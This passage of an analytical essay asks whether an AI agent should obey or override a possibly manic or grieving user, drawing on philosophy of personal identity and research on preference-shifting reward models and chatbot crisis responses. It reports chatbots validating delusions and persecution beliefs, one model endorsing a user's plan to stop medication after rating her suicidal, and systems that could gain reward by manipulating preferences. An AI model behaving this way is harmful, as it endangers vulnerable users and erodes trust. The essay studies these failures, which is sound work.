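Her rule as written doesn't bind her even for a night, because she never gave up the right to change her mind. If she cancels it at 3 a.m., an agent that presumes she has capacity should send the $18,000 after a reminder, just as an obedient agent would. To prevent this, she would have to write, while well, that she can't cancel the rule overnight.

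Dana has left no instructions about the drunken message or the resignation, so the agent has to fall back on one of the other three approaches. She might add a rule about late-night messages after regretting one, but few people would think to write a rule for the night after a death in the family, and many users will never write any rules. The $200 for her mother is much simpler, since Dana can tell the agent once to send it every month and nobody has to judge her state of mind.

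## Whether an earlier self may overrule a later one

If Dana did make her one-night rule impossible to cancel at 3 a.m., she could be awake at that hour and give the agent an instruction that contradicts it. People who know P call him a "different person" when he is manic. If that were literally true of Dana, her directive would be an order about someone else's savings.

### The Russian nobleman

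The philosopher Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, whatever he says later. If he loses his ideals, she is to regard the man asking as someone else. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document. (If she were merely his agent, the law would have her follow the new instruction.)

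Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably refuse. On his view, a person survives over time in roughly the way a nation does. Once we know how much of England's people and government carried on after the Norman Conquest, there is no further fact about whether it was still the same nation. Memories, intentions and character traits likewise connect the parts of a person's life, and these connections can be strong or weak. When they are weak, we can speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife made her promise to an earlier self who is gone, so nobody can release her from it, just as nobody can release us from a promise to a dead friend to help his children.

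But Parfit applies this reasoning only to people who are thinking clearly. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, he can't cancel the promise by begging for one, because addiction clouds his judgment. We can explain this without treating him as two different people. Parfit treats extreme stress, pain and the case of Odysseus at the mast the same way. He says most of us think that a person whose judgment isn't clouded can always release others from promises made to him.

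If mania or drink has impaired Dana's judgment, her agent can hold her to her rule without any theory of successive selves. The theory matters only if her judgment is clear and she simply wants something else now, and it has problems in that case.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, points out that if the middle-aged Russian is a different self, then the young man has signed away someone else's inheritance. On Parfit's account, one self can't bind another by a promise. Twenty years will have changed the wife too, so she may not be the person who made the promise. By the same logic, she may be the young man's widow rather than the wife whose consent the document requires. Beck also notes that the husband keeps many of his old memories and traits, which should leave him at least some right to release her from the promise.

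The same thing happens to Dana. If the manic Dana is a separate self, the money in the account is presumably as much hers as the well Dana's. The well Dana could also refuse to pay the manic one's debts because they were someone else's, though I doubt any bank would accept that.

Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, raised a different objection. According to *Critique of deontology and utilitarianism* (2023), a teaching handout on his work, he held that my future projects are still mine, however much they differ from my present ones. We can ask which should give way only because both belong to one person, and there would be no way to settle the question between two separate selves. He also insisted that people always judge their lives from where they now stand. The young Russian is sure at twenty-five that his later self will be corrupt, but the older man may have learned something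 about land or peasants that the younger one doesn't know.

Dana is in a better position than he is because she has been manic before and recovered. When she calls her 3 a.m. plans worthless, she is speaking from experience.

It is probably best to treat Dana as one person with a practical problem. Christine Korsgaard's reply to Parfit, *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, argues that we see ourselves as single agents for practical reasons, not because of a metaphysical theory. People who want conflicting things still end up doing only one of them. Dana has one bank account and can't both send the money and keep it. In a lecture published by Tanner Lectures (2024), the economist Thomas Schelling declines to say whether there really are two selves, but observes that people who put the alarm clock across the room manage themselves much as they would manage somebody else. His examples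 include drinking and spending binges.

### Margo

The best-known argument for letting an earlier self overrule a later one comes from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he discusses Margo, who has Alzheimer's disease, paints, enjoys music, reads mystery novels without keeping her place, and seems remarkably happy. Dworkin supposes that years earlier, when competent, she signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He argues that if she now caught pneumonia, her doctors should follow the document and let her die.

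Dworkin reasons that people have two kinds of interests. Experiential interests are interests in enjoying things, and Margo still has plenty of these. Critical interests are interests in one's life going well as a whole, by one's own standards. Margo can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so only her earlier view is available. On his account, people have a right to run their own lives so that they can shape them by their own convictions, and this right outlasts the ability to exercise it. He calls this precedent autonomy. Gergel and Owen define it as the idea that what people preferred while autonomous trumps what they prefer when they are not.

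Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people have the sort of life plan Dworkin describes. People who sign such documents know little about what dementia will be like for them, and may expect to be miserable but turn out to be content. Margo can no longer reconsider hers. Dresser thinks the doctors should be guided by the interests Margo has now, which include staying alive.

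Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between them in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). Many people with Alzheimer's can't plan or remember their lives as a whole, but they still value things. Valuing something is more than wanting it, because it includes thinking it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. A smoker who wants a cigarette might be delighted to lose the craving. A woman who can no longer cook safely may still value looking after herself, and feel ashamed when somebody takes the pan away. Jaworska thinks this capacity to value is enough to give the woman's present wishes authority, and that other people should help her act on what she values. Dworkin's argument would then apply at most to patients who have stopped valuing anything.

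### When the earlier self comes back

Dworkin's argument is stronger when the condition is temporary. If Margo's doctors ignore her document and give her antibiotics, it is hard to find anyone who is worse off, because the woman who signed it will never know. Dana will be back in a few weeks with the same convictions, and she will have to live on whatever is left. Following her directive also only makes her wait a night, while following Margo's means letting Margo die. But Dworkin assumes that the present person can no longer run her life by her own convictions. If Dana still can, precedent autonomy gives the agent no reason to overrule her.

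Most of Dresser's objections are weaker in P's case. He has been through about twenty admissions, so he knows what mania is like, and he can revoke his directive whenever he wants between episodes. Her point about ignorance does apply to a first episode and to bereavement, which few people have experienced often enough to write rules for. Her point about present interests still has some force, because a program that refuses instructions could frighten or enrage a manic person, but that person's interests next month also count.

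Jaworska's view is the awkward one, because mania doesn't take away the capacity to value. At 3 a.m. Dana may value backing brave people and think she would be a coward to stop caring about it. If valuing were enough to make an order authoritative, the agent would have to send the $18,000.

I don't think it is enough here. Jaworska's patients often know what matters to them and need help achieving it, and Dana may have chosen a bad way to pursue what matters to her because she can't see that she could lose the money. An agent could take what she values seriously but question the amount, for instance by offering to send $500 tonight. That won't satisfy someone who is certain the venture will succeed, but it at least avoids treating everything she cares about that night as a symptom.

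### Three grounds for siding with the well self

The well Dana's better reasoning is some reason to let her overrule her later self, but the better reasoner shouldn't always prevail. When manic, P may believe that he is an inspired scientist who has read every book ever written, including those from the future, and nobody would want him to choose investments in that state. But the nobleman is a counterexample. At fifty he has more experience than he had at twenty-five and may well argue better. If the better reasoner should prevail, his wife should revoke the document, and the young man was wrong to bind himself. Calm people can also deceive themselves. Dana may have spent years producing sensible reasons to stay in a job she hates, and seen through them all on the night after a death.

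Another reason to favor the well self is that its values last longer. Dana has wanted to have some savings for years, but has wanted to give them to this venture only since Tuesday. Gergel and Owen add that a person's preferences can change within a single manic episode, so the agent might not find stable manic preferences to follow. But someone who is depressed for ten months of the year may spend far more time wanting to be left alone than wanting company, and we wouldn't conclude that the depressed wish has more authority. Duration also counts against every real change of mind at first, including a woman's decision to leave a marriage of thirty years.

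The third ground is that the person will approve afterwards. This test suits a recurring condition because the agent can ask the person after each episode. P's settled view, looking back, is that compulsory treatment began too late, and that is better evidence than anyone's guess about what he would say. But approval often depends on how things turn out. If the venture thrives, Dana may be annoyed that the agent held her money, even though the hold was reasonable at the time.

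A user can also come to approve of whatever the agent did. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected option less, mostly when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. If Dana never had a firm view about this venture, she might approve afterward whether the agent made the payment or held it. Her approval would then not show which policy was right.

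Some people value what they see or make while manic. Imagine a songwriter who, in three sleepless weeks, writes most of an album and runs up $9,000 of debt. When he recovers, he hates the debt but keeps the songs. If an agent had canceled his studio bookings on behalf of his well self because he seemed manic, it would have done something his well self didn't want. Kay Jamison, who asked in advance for treatment she might later refuse, wrote in her memoir that she would choose to have the illness if she could have lithium with it. A person who has recovered may reject only the spending, so a directive that covers large payments is easier to defend than one that covers everything the person wants during an episode.

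All three grounds usually support overruling a manic person who gives away the contents of his flat. He is reasoning badly, the wish is new, and he has regretted it every time before. I would be comfortable with an agent refusing to help him if he had asked it in advance to refuse. The grounds conflict in the case of Dana's resignation, and there the agent has little justification for favouring what Dana wanted last week.

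### Will and preference

The UN disability committee wants everyone to follow a disabled person's "will and preferences", but gives no rule for when the two conflict. The British psychiatrist George Szmukler (2019) offers one in *"Capacity", "best interests", "will and preferences"*. On his reading, a preference is a desire or inclination that a person expresses now. Their will is made up of deeply held and fairly stable beliefs, values and commitments that fit together reasonably well. The two usually agree, but when they seriously conflict, Szmukler would generally give priority to the will.

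This has two advantages for Dana. It applies to anyone, whatever the diagnosis, so a grieving or drunk user gets the same treatment as one with bipolar disorder. It also doesn't require the agent to call her a different person, because both the will to keep some savings and the preference for sending them away are hers.

Still, the distinction relies on stability and coherence, so the same counterexamples apply. It works well for the drunken message if Dana decided long ago to leave her former partner alone, but badly for someone whose will is changing, because a new commitment looks just like a passing preference until it has lasted a while. The nobleman's wife could say that his will is to give the land away and that keeping it is only a current preference, but it would be silly to say so after he had preferred to keep it for ten years.

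### The same problem in alignment theory

Researchers on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people want, have also encountered this problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts with a user called Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her first instruction has the same form as Dana's rule about the $18,000.

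The usual model for such a system is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′*. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) scores the step, and the system tries to maximize the total score. This model assumes that the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*θ, and the system's actions can affect the next θ. The same transfer might then score +50 for the manic Dana and −50 for the well one.

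If one course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the system can take it. Often there isn't one, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases "normatively ambiguous". In their example, the system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 by his original preferences and +100 once he believes them. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step loses 100 the first time and gains 100 each time after, so over three or more steps it scores highest by converting him.

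Preferring the original Bob doesn't solve the problem in general. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system first encountered him, it would work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues borrow another example from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that scores everything by his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates every step at −10.

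Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose reward counts and find a fault in each. The table applies them to Dana.

| Objective | Whose scoring counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Dana's at each moment | If she rates manic nights highest, the agent gains by keeping her awake |
| Final reward | Dana's at the end | The agent may do anything that leaves her content at the end, including talking her round |
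| Initial reward | Dana's when the agent learned her preferences | If she signed up during an episode, the agent keeps serving her manic preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those of the Danas who would have existed without the agent | Mania is part of her natural course, so it gets a share of the vote |
| Constrained real-time | Dana's at each moment, but the agent must not change how her preferences develop | Persuading her to go to bed might break the rule |
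| Myopic reward | Dana's now, for one step only | The agent ignores next month's rent, and can still influence her |
| Privileged reward | Those of one Dana whom the designer picks | Someone has to justify the pick, and serving that Dana's goals can still change her, as with Derek |
| ParetoUD | Those of every Dana she could become, none of whom may do worse than if the agent did nothing | Often the agent can do nothing at all |

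Carroll and colleagues liken real-time reward to recommender systems that maximize clicks, and final reward to the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery. Substituted judgment is a privileged reward, in which the designer chooses to go by the preferences Dana has when well.

ParetoUD never makes any version of Dana worse off than she would be without the agent, so when the well Dana and the manic Dana disagree about the transfer, it favors whichever one prefers what would happen anyway. This protects her savings if the transfer needs the agent to send it. The well Dana would score the transfer badly, so the agent may not send it. But if Dana has already scheduled the transfer through her bank, the money will go unless the agent cancels it. The manic Dana would score canceling badly, so ParetoUD forbids that instead.

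The mathematics also can't show which changes in a person are bad. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence on Bob can seem welcome if the story is different but the numbers are the same. For example, we might replace the conspiracy theories with a course of therapy that he dreads and later values. They also acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a preference about which of one's own preferences should win. This is a serious limitation here because Dana's rule is such a preference. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

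Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes the ParetoUD test, so the test would often recommend it. They instead divide preferences into layers, from short-term wants, through practical goals and commitments, to values. They also propose limits on what an AI system may do to a person over time: it should not set the layers against each other, shift preferences too far or too fast, or make false beliefs worse. The first of these limits resembles Szmukler's concern with a coherent will.

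A further limit, "reflective endorsement", turns later approval into a formal test:

*D*(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events and θ_T is the person's preference state at a final time *T*. *D* measures how dissatisfied she would then be with what happened, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer allows. The result depends on *T*. If *T* falls in August, when Dana is well, she may approve of the agent for having held her money in June. If it falls during her next episode, she may be furious about the same hold. Kanwal and Tran mention that the test could cover a period of time instead of one moment. A designer could also count only the days when she is well, but that would again give one of Dana's states priority over the others. Kanwal and Tran leave *D* and ε open, so for now this makes the problem more precise but doesn't give an agent a test it could run.

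Their last constraint is more useful at 3 a.m. When a system is unsure what someone wants, or her preferences conflict or keep changing, it should favor actions that keep her future options open. The agent can apply this without deciding which Dana is right, because money sent to the venture tonight may never come back, and it can usually still be sent tomorrow.

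## Whether an AI agent can tell that capacity is lost

If an agent holds Dana's money whenever it is unsure of her capacity, it needs a way to become sure, or it will hold nearly everything. An agent that simply obeys her doesn't have to decide whether she lacks capacity tonight, but one that applies substituted judgment or best interests does. An agent that enforces a directive usually does too, although a rule triggered by the size of a payment can postpone that decision until she tries to cancel the rule.

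The agent would have to notice that Dana is manic, judge whether the mania has taken away her ability to decide about this $18,000, and respond in a way that helps her. It could do one of these well and still fail at the next. For example, it might recognize the mania but wrongly conclude that she can't decide anything, or judge her capacity correctly but tell her so in a way that leads her to go straight to her bank's app.

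### How well clinicians agree

A clinician normally assesses capacity in an interview, by explaining the decision and asking questions that test the four abilities. The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment is one of the most widely used structured versions of this interview. *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* reports excellent agreement between clinicians who used it to score the same psychiatric inpatients.

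But clinicians can agree on a patient's scores and still disagree about where incapacity begins. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* applied two sets of cutoffs to the same 37 patients. 84% failed on at least one ability with cutoffs based on normal scores, compared with 62% with cutoffs that experts had set, so the status of eight people depended on the choice of cutoff. *Medical Decision-Making Incapacity among Newly Diagnosed Older Patients with Hematological Malignancy* used a five-level scale and found that 28 of 114 patients fell short of full competence. Half of those 28 were only one level below the top, so moving the line down one level would have cut the rate from about 25% to 12%.

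Clinicians who don't use a structured interview miss many patients who lack capacity. Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients*, studied 195 people admitted to a medical ward in Lausanne. Thirty-eight were unconscious or severely impaired. A senior psychiatrist found that another 14 could not consent to treatment. Experienced clinicians identified 8 of those 14, and a questionnaire identified only 5. The clinicians rarely made the opposite mistake, agreeing with the psychiatrist about 96.5% of the patients who had capacity.

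Fourteen patients is a small sample, and the psychiatrist may have misjudged some of them. Still, the clinicians missed nearly half, even though they could question the patients at the bedside. An AI agent would also have to be tested against someone's judgment of capacity, and it is hard to show that a system is 99% accurate if the experts who supply the right answers disagree in more than 1% of cases.

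### What an agent has instead

Dana's agent has her words, the time, her accounts, a long record of what she usually does, and perhaps sleep data from a watch, but it can't see her pacing around the kitchen.

| Evidence | What might suggest an episode or drink | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Longer messages, jumps between topics, unusual typing errors | Excitement, dictation, a new phone |
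| Hour | Orders at 3 a.m. | A night shift, a newborn, travel |
| Spending | A large payment to someone new | A house move, a real opportunity |
| Sleep data | Three hours a night for a week | A deadline, a watch left on the bedside table |
| Past behavior | Orders like those before her last episode | She may do the same things when well |

The agent's main advantage over a clinician meeting Dana for the first time is its record of her past behavior. It can tell whether she often sends emails at midnight when she is well, and it can keep watching for weeks.

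But the signs also tend to occur together for innocent reasons. A newborn would explain the short nights, the 3 a.m. messages, the typing errors and the sudden spending, so an agent that counted these as four separate pieces of evidence would be far too confident. On the night after the death in her family, the agent might read in her email exactly what had happened and still be unable to tell whether she could decide about her job.

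The agent could question Dana, as a clinician would. Asked what would happen to her savings if the venture failed, a manic Dana could correctly answer that she would lose them, and add that it won't fail. Her certainty might show that she doesn't appreciate the risk to herself. But healthy founders and investors say much the same, so the agent would need some way to tell her certainty from theirs.

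### Google's arithmetic test

Google (2008) offered a much simpler check in Mail Goggles, an optional Gmail feature. After the user clicked "send", it displayed a few arithmetic problems to verify that the user was "in the right state of mind". Jon Perlow, the engineer who wrote it, had once sent a late-night email asking an ex-girlfriend to get back together. By default the feature ran only late on weekend nights, but users could change the schedule. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), it ran between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. and gave users 60 seconds to solve five problems.

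The test measured whether someone could do quick sums at that moment. Drinking impairs this, so Dana might well fail on the night of the message to her former partner. She might pass easily while manic, and grief might not stop her from adding 37 and 19. Someone bad at arithmetic could fail it sober. None of the questions concerned the email, so a pass did not show that the user had thought about who would read it or how they themselves would feel about it in the morning.

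Failing the Mail Goggles arithmetic test didn't stop the email either. Math Goes Pop's *Math as Your Wingman* (2008) complains that a user who failed just got another five problems and a fresh 60 seconds. In practice, Mail Goggles delayed an email by a minute or so and reminded users that they had expected to need the delay. Much of its ability to target drunken emails came from its schedule, because an email sent at 1 a.m. on a Saturday is more likely to be drunken than one sent at noon on a Tuesday, regardless of how well the sender does arithmetic.

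A Google spokesperson called Mail Goggles "admittedly tongue-in-cheek", according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *37 + 19 = ?* (2008). Google later withdrew it, and gHacks' *Use Mail Goggles to Avoid Sending Embarassing Mail* pointed readers instead to Undo Send, which gives everyone a few seconds to cancel an email without testing them. The block on drunken messages that London and Heidari endorse relies on the same sort of arithmetic, so it would be equally poor at detecting mania or grief.

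### Recognizing a crisis in a single message

Language models can use much more of what a person writes. For *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) drew two samples from about 239,000 messages in 12 public mental-health datasets. Four people with backgrounds in psychology or mental health, or with lived experience, labeled 206 messages as showing no crisis or one of six kinds of crisis: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risky behavior. Three language models labeled the same messages.

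The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The experts averaged 0.553 with one another, and the best model, GPT-4o-mini, averaged 0.645 with the experts. These scores don't show that the model was a better judge, because a model that gives the most common reading of a message can agree with each expert more than the experts agree with one another. But they do suggest that a small, cheap model from 2024 could recognize a crisis in text.

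Agreement was weakest on the kinds of message most relevant to Dana. When one expert labeled a message as an anxiety crisis, another labeled it as no crisis about half the time. There was no category for mania. The closest category to a manic spending spree was risky behavior, where the same kind of disagreement occurred 36% of the time between experts and 52% of the time between the model and the experts.

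Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues then gave five models 2,046 other messages, with no instructions, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). GPT-5-nano gave harmful replies 0.26% of the time and Grok-4-fast 2.79%. For messages about self-harm, the rates were 1.2% and 17.5%. GPT-4o-mini, the best at recognizing crises, had the lowest average score for its own replies, although it was also the grader.

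These are single messages without any history, and about 60% of them showed no crisis, a far smaller share than in ordinary use. An agent with years of conversations with Dana might do better, but it might do worse if it had to pick her message out of millions of ordinary ones.

### Recognizing distress and still replying badly

Good detection doesn't guarantee a good response, even when the same model does both. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) tested this with simulated conversations, using 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions to create 30 fictional users. A language model played each user through 16 turns of growing distress, once with a delusion and once without. The delusions were that the AI was sentient, that the user's bond with it could replace everything else, or that the user had a divine mission. Six models played the chatbot, producing 4,200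 conversations in all.

Without delusions, every model endorsed false beliefs in fewer than 6% of its replies. With delusions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 5%, Llama-3.3-70B rose to 41%, and three smaller open models rose to between 53% and 61%.

The researchers also had models rate the user's distress before replying. In the last four turns, when the user talked about self-harm or harming others, the models gave the highest rating at least 88% of the time, even when the user was delusional, so they recognized the distress. But rating it first barely changed their replies to delusional users. Across the four open models, it raised the share of replies in those turns that directed the user to help from 47% to 58% in ordinary distress, but only from 36% to 38% when the user was delusional.

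One failure involved no delusion. The simulated user, a widowed retired teacher, had stopped taking her blood pressure medication and asked the chatbot, Qwen3-30B, not to call anyone. The model rated her distress at the highest of three levels and wrote that she intended to die. Despite this assessment, it replied that it would honor her request and praised her courage in letting go.

Dana's agent could make the same mistake with money. It might correctly record that she seems manic and then send the $18,000 because she asked so warmly. A fixed rule outside the model that held the payment whenever the rating passed a threshold would prevent that failure, but it would depend entirely on the rating being right.

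The ratings of delusion were much less reliable than the ratings of distress. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly reported a delusion in 62% of turns that had none, including one about a worried daughter who wanted to try sage and lavender oil for her sick mother. OLMo-3-7B made almost no false reports but missed 80% of the real delusions. Qwen3-30B rated delusions best, with 3% false reports and 21% missed, but its replies were still among the worst. Having the model look specifically for delusions and write itself advice on how to respond helped most, raising the rate at which the open models directed deluded users to help from 36% to 45%.

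GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost entirely avoided these failures, which shows that a language model can. But neither model had to decide whether to make a payment, and none of the simulated users was manic and cheerfully investing. A user in Dana's mood gives a model much less reason for alarm than a user who describes hurting herself.

### Experts disagree about good replies too

Developers can only train a model to respond well if someone can recognize a good response. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, tried to automate the judging of replies to users with psychosis. They rewrote 16 published case descriptions as messages from a user, collected replies from four models, and asked seven yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it validated the delusion or failed to suggest professional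 help. Two people answered all 448 questions, agreeing with a kappa of 0.80, and then settled their differences. Three language models answered the same questions, and their agreement with the settled answers was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three scored 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

A model like this could check an agent's replies after an episode. It can't detect whether Dana is ill, because every message in the study came from someone with psychosis. The two human raters had no clinical training, although psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the questions.

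The scoring questions are open to dispute. Reese and colleagues count it against a reply if it challenges the delusion, gives any practical advice beyond a referral, or encourages the user to keep talking. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives, as an example of good behavior, a reply to a user who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply says this is impossible, teaches a breathing exercise and invites the user to keep talking, so it would seem to fail all three tests. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians and reports that they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

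Reese and colleagues also mark a reply down for labeling the user's beliefs as symptoms, since that can stigmatize people and put them off treatment. By that standard, an agent holding Dana's payment would do better to tell her it is doing so because of her own rule than to tell her she seems manic.

### From distress to capacity

None of these studies asked whether a user could make a particular decision. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest, so that researchers could study the patterns without reading users' private messages.

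One of the ratings measured the user's vulnerability. Its "moderate" level covers acute distress, major life disruption, or "compromised decision-making capacity". Its "severe" level requires severely compromised capacity, for example in an acute crisis. About one conversation in 300 was rated severe. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match.

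The scale also doesn't separate distress from incapacity, as Dana's agent would need to. A man whose wife has just left him, and who is in acute distress with his life in disarray, would count as at least moderately vulnerable, but he may still be able to decide to sell the car. The scale's approach is reasonable in a study of who might be at risk from bad advice. An agent that used it to justify refusing someone's orders would repeat the error of inferring incapacity from a person's condition.

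To judge capacity properly, an agent would have to question Dana about the payment itself and compare her answers with a clinician's assessment of the same decision. This test is possible in principle, but it would probably have to start with decisions about money that people make in hospital, because clinicians are available there to assess them.

### How many warnings would be right

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if it is looking for something rare. Let *p* be the share of users who are unwell. The detector's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of unwell users it flags, and its specificity, *c*, is the share of well users it leaves alone. The share of flags that are right is then

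*sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

Suppose 0.07% of users are unwell, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Of 100,000 users, 70 are unwell, and the detector flags 63 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,930 who are well, or about 999. Only 63 of the 1,062 flags, about 6%, are correct.

Now suppose that Dana has enrolled in a scheme of this kind because she has had several episodes, and that she is unwell 10% of the time. Over 1,000 days, the same detector flags 90 of her 100 unwell days and 9 of her 900 well days. About 91% of those flags are right. This share is higher because unwell days are more common, while the detector is no more accurate than before.

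Real error rates may be worse than these. The table repeats the calculation with figures from the studies above. The results are again only an illustration, because none of those studies measured how well anyone detects mania in an agent's users.

| Error rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags right if 0.07% are unwell | Flags right if unwell 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative detector | 90% | 99% | 6% | 91% |
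| Experienced clinicians (Fassassi and colleagues) | 57% | 96.5% | 1% | 64% |
| Qwen3-30B detecting delusions (Aquilina and colleagues) | 79% | 97% | 2% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B detecting delusions (Aquilina and colleagues) | 91% | 38% | 0.1% | 14% |

The two language models had to distinguish deluded users from distressed ones. That is harder than distinguishing deluded users from people asking about spreadsheets, so the models might raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use. But a detector as poor as Llama-3.1-8B would be useless for Dana too.

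The 0.07% figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about that share of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and some users may be in both groups. At a prevalence of 0.15%, about 12% of the illustrative detector's flags would be right. Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability in one conversation in 300, which is a higher rate, but their category is broader and one person in crisis may have many conversations.

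OpenAI acknowledges that its figures come from imperfect detection. In a footnote, it compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and says that catching a useful share of cases means tolerating some false positives. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of users couldn't by itself have produced an estimate as low as 0.07%, so OpenAI's method must be more selective or must correct for its mistakes. If a detector wrongly flagged only 0.05% of well users and still caught 90% of the unwell ones, about 56% of its flags would be correct. But a detector that selective usually misses more unwell people.

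The agent could look for signs of illness only when someone orders an unusually large payment at 3 a.m., rather than checking everyone all the time. The proportion of unwell people would be higher in this group than among users in general. The agent would then have to avoid counting the hour and the amount a second time as evidence of illness.

Enrollment is the more promising option. It raises the proportion of correct flags, and it lets Dana tell the agent which signs to look for, as P did for his doctors. It also keeps the agent from monitoring the mental health of people who never asked it to. It does little for someone in a first episode, who has had no reason to enroll. The 91% is also only the chance that Dana is unwell when the agent flags her, and she may be unwell but still have the capacity to decide about the payment. If she kept that capacity on a third of her unwell days, a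 flag would be right about her capacity only about 61% of the time.

### When the agent has fed the delusion

The agent may have been talking to Dana all evening, as well as observing. "AI psychosis" is an informal name, not a diagnosis, for delusions that develop or worsen during heavy use of chatbots. The 40 cases behind the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues came from news reports, court documents and people's own accounts. They are reason to take the risk seriously, but we can't tell from them how common such delusions are or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

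Sharma and colleagues found the pattern in ordinary use. In some conversations, Claude told users who believed they were being persecuted that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED", and treated technical glitches as proof. In others, it agreed that users were prophets or gods. In 0.076% of conversations, the potential to distort the user's view of reality was severe, though this category also includes fabricated information. In 0.048%, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgments or actions, so training on those ratings could make the problem worse.

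Some users also regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". An agent that wrote Dana's message to her former partner would be a poor judge of whether it sounded like her.

Agreement seems to make further agreement more likely. Aquilina and colleagues counted how many consecutive replies had accepted the user's premises before the user mentioned harm. After four or more, models directed deluded users to help in 24% of replies, compared with 60% for users who were distressed but not deluded. This is a correlation, and weaker models may have been worse both at questioning premises and at directing users to help. The distress ratings stayed high, which suggests that a long, agreeable conversation impairs a model's response more than its ability to detect distress.

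A separate model could make the check using only the order, Dana's directive and her past behavior, so that hours of praise for the venture wouldn't influence it. But it would miss whatever the conversation revealed about her state. Her past behavior might also be unreliable evidence. If the agent has spent three weeks helping her plan the venture, it is partly responsible for the late nights and small payments that now look normal for her.

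## Whether an agent can predict what the person would have chosen

Suppose the agent somehow knows that Dana can't decide about the $18,000 tonight. To use substituted judgment, it still has to predict what she would decide if she were well. People who make such predictions for their relatives are often wrong. An agent with years of Dana's email might predict more accurately, or it might make the same mistakes with more confidence.

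### How often relatives guess right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and each surrogate separately predicted the patient's answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than the others, and having discussed treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

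The situations were hypothetical because researchers can't ask a patient in a coma what she wants. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that more than 90% of them involved treatment needed to save or sustain life. So the 68% is only a rough guide to how well Dana's sister would predict Dana's view of a business.

A later review of studies that included dementia (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024, in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*) found a median agreement of 71% between surrogates and patients, with results from 33% to 100%. These studies give weaker evidence that talking beforehand doesn't help. In one, of 300 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates predicted more accurately if the patient had discussed end-of-life care with them in detail. In another, of 60 pairs, surrogates were right 51% of the time about treatment in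 the patient's current health, but only 36% of the time about treatment after a severe stroke and coma.

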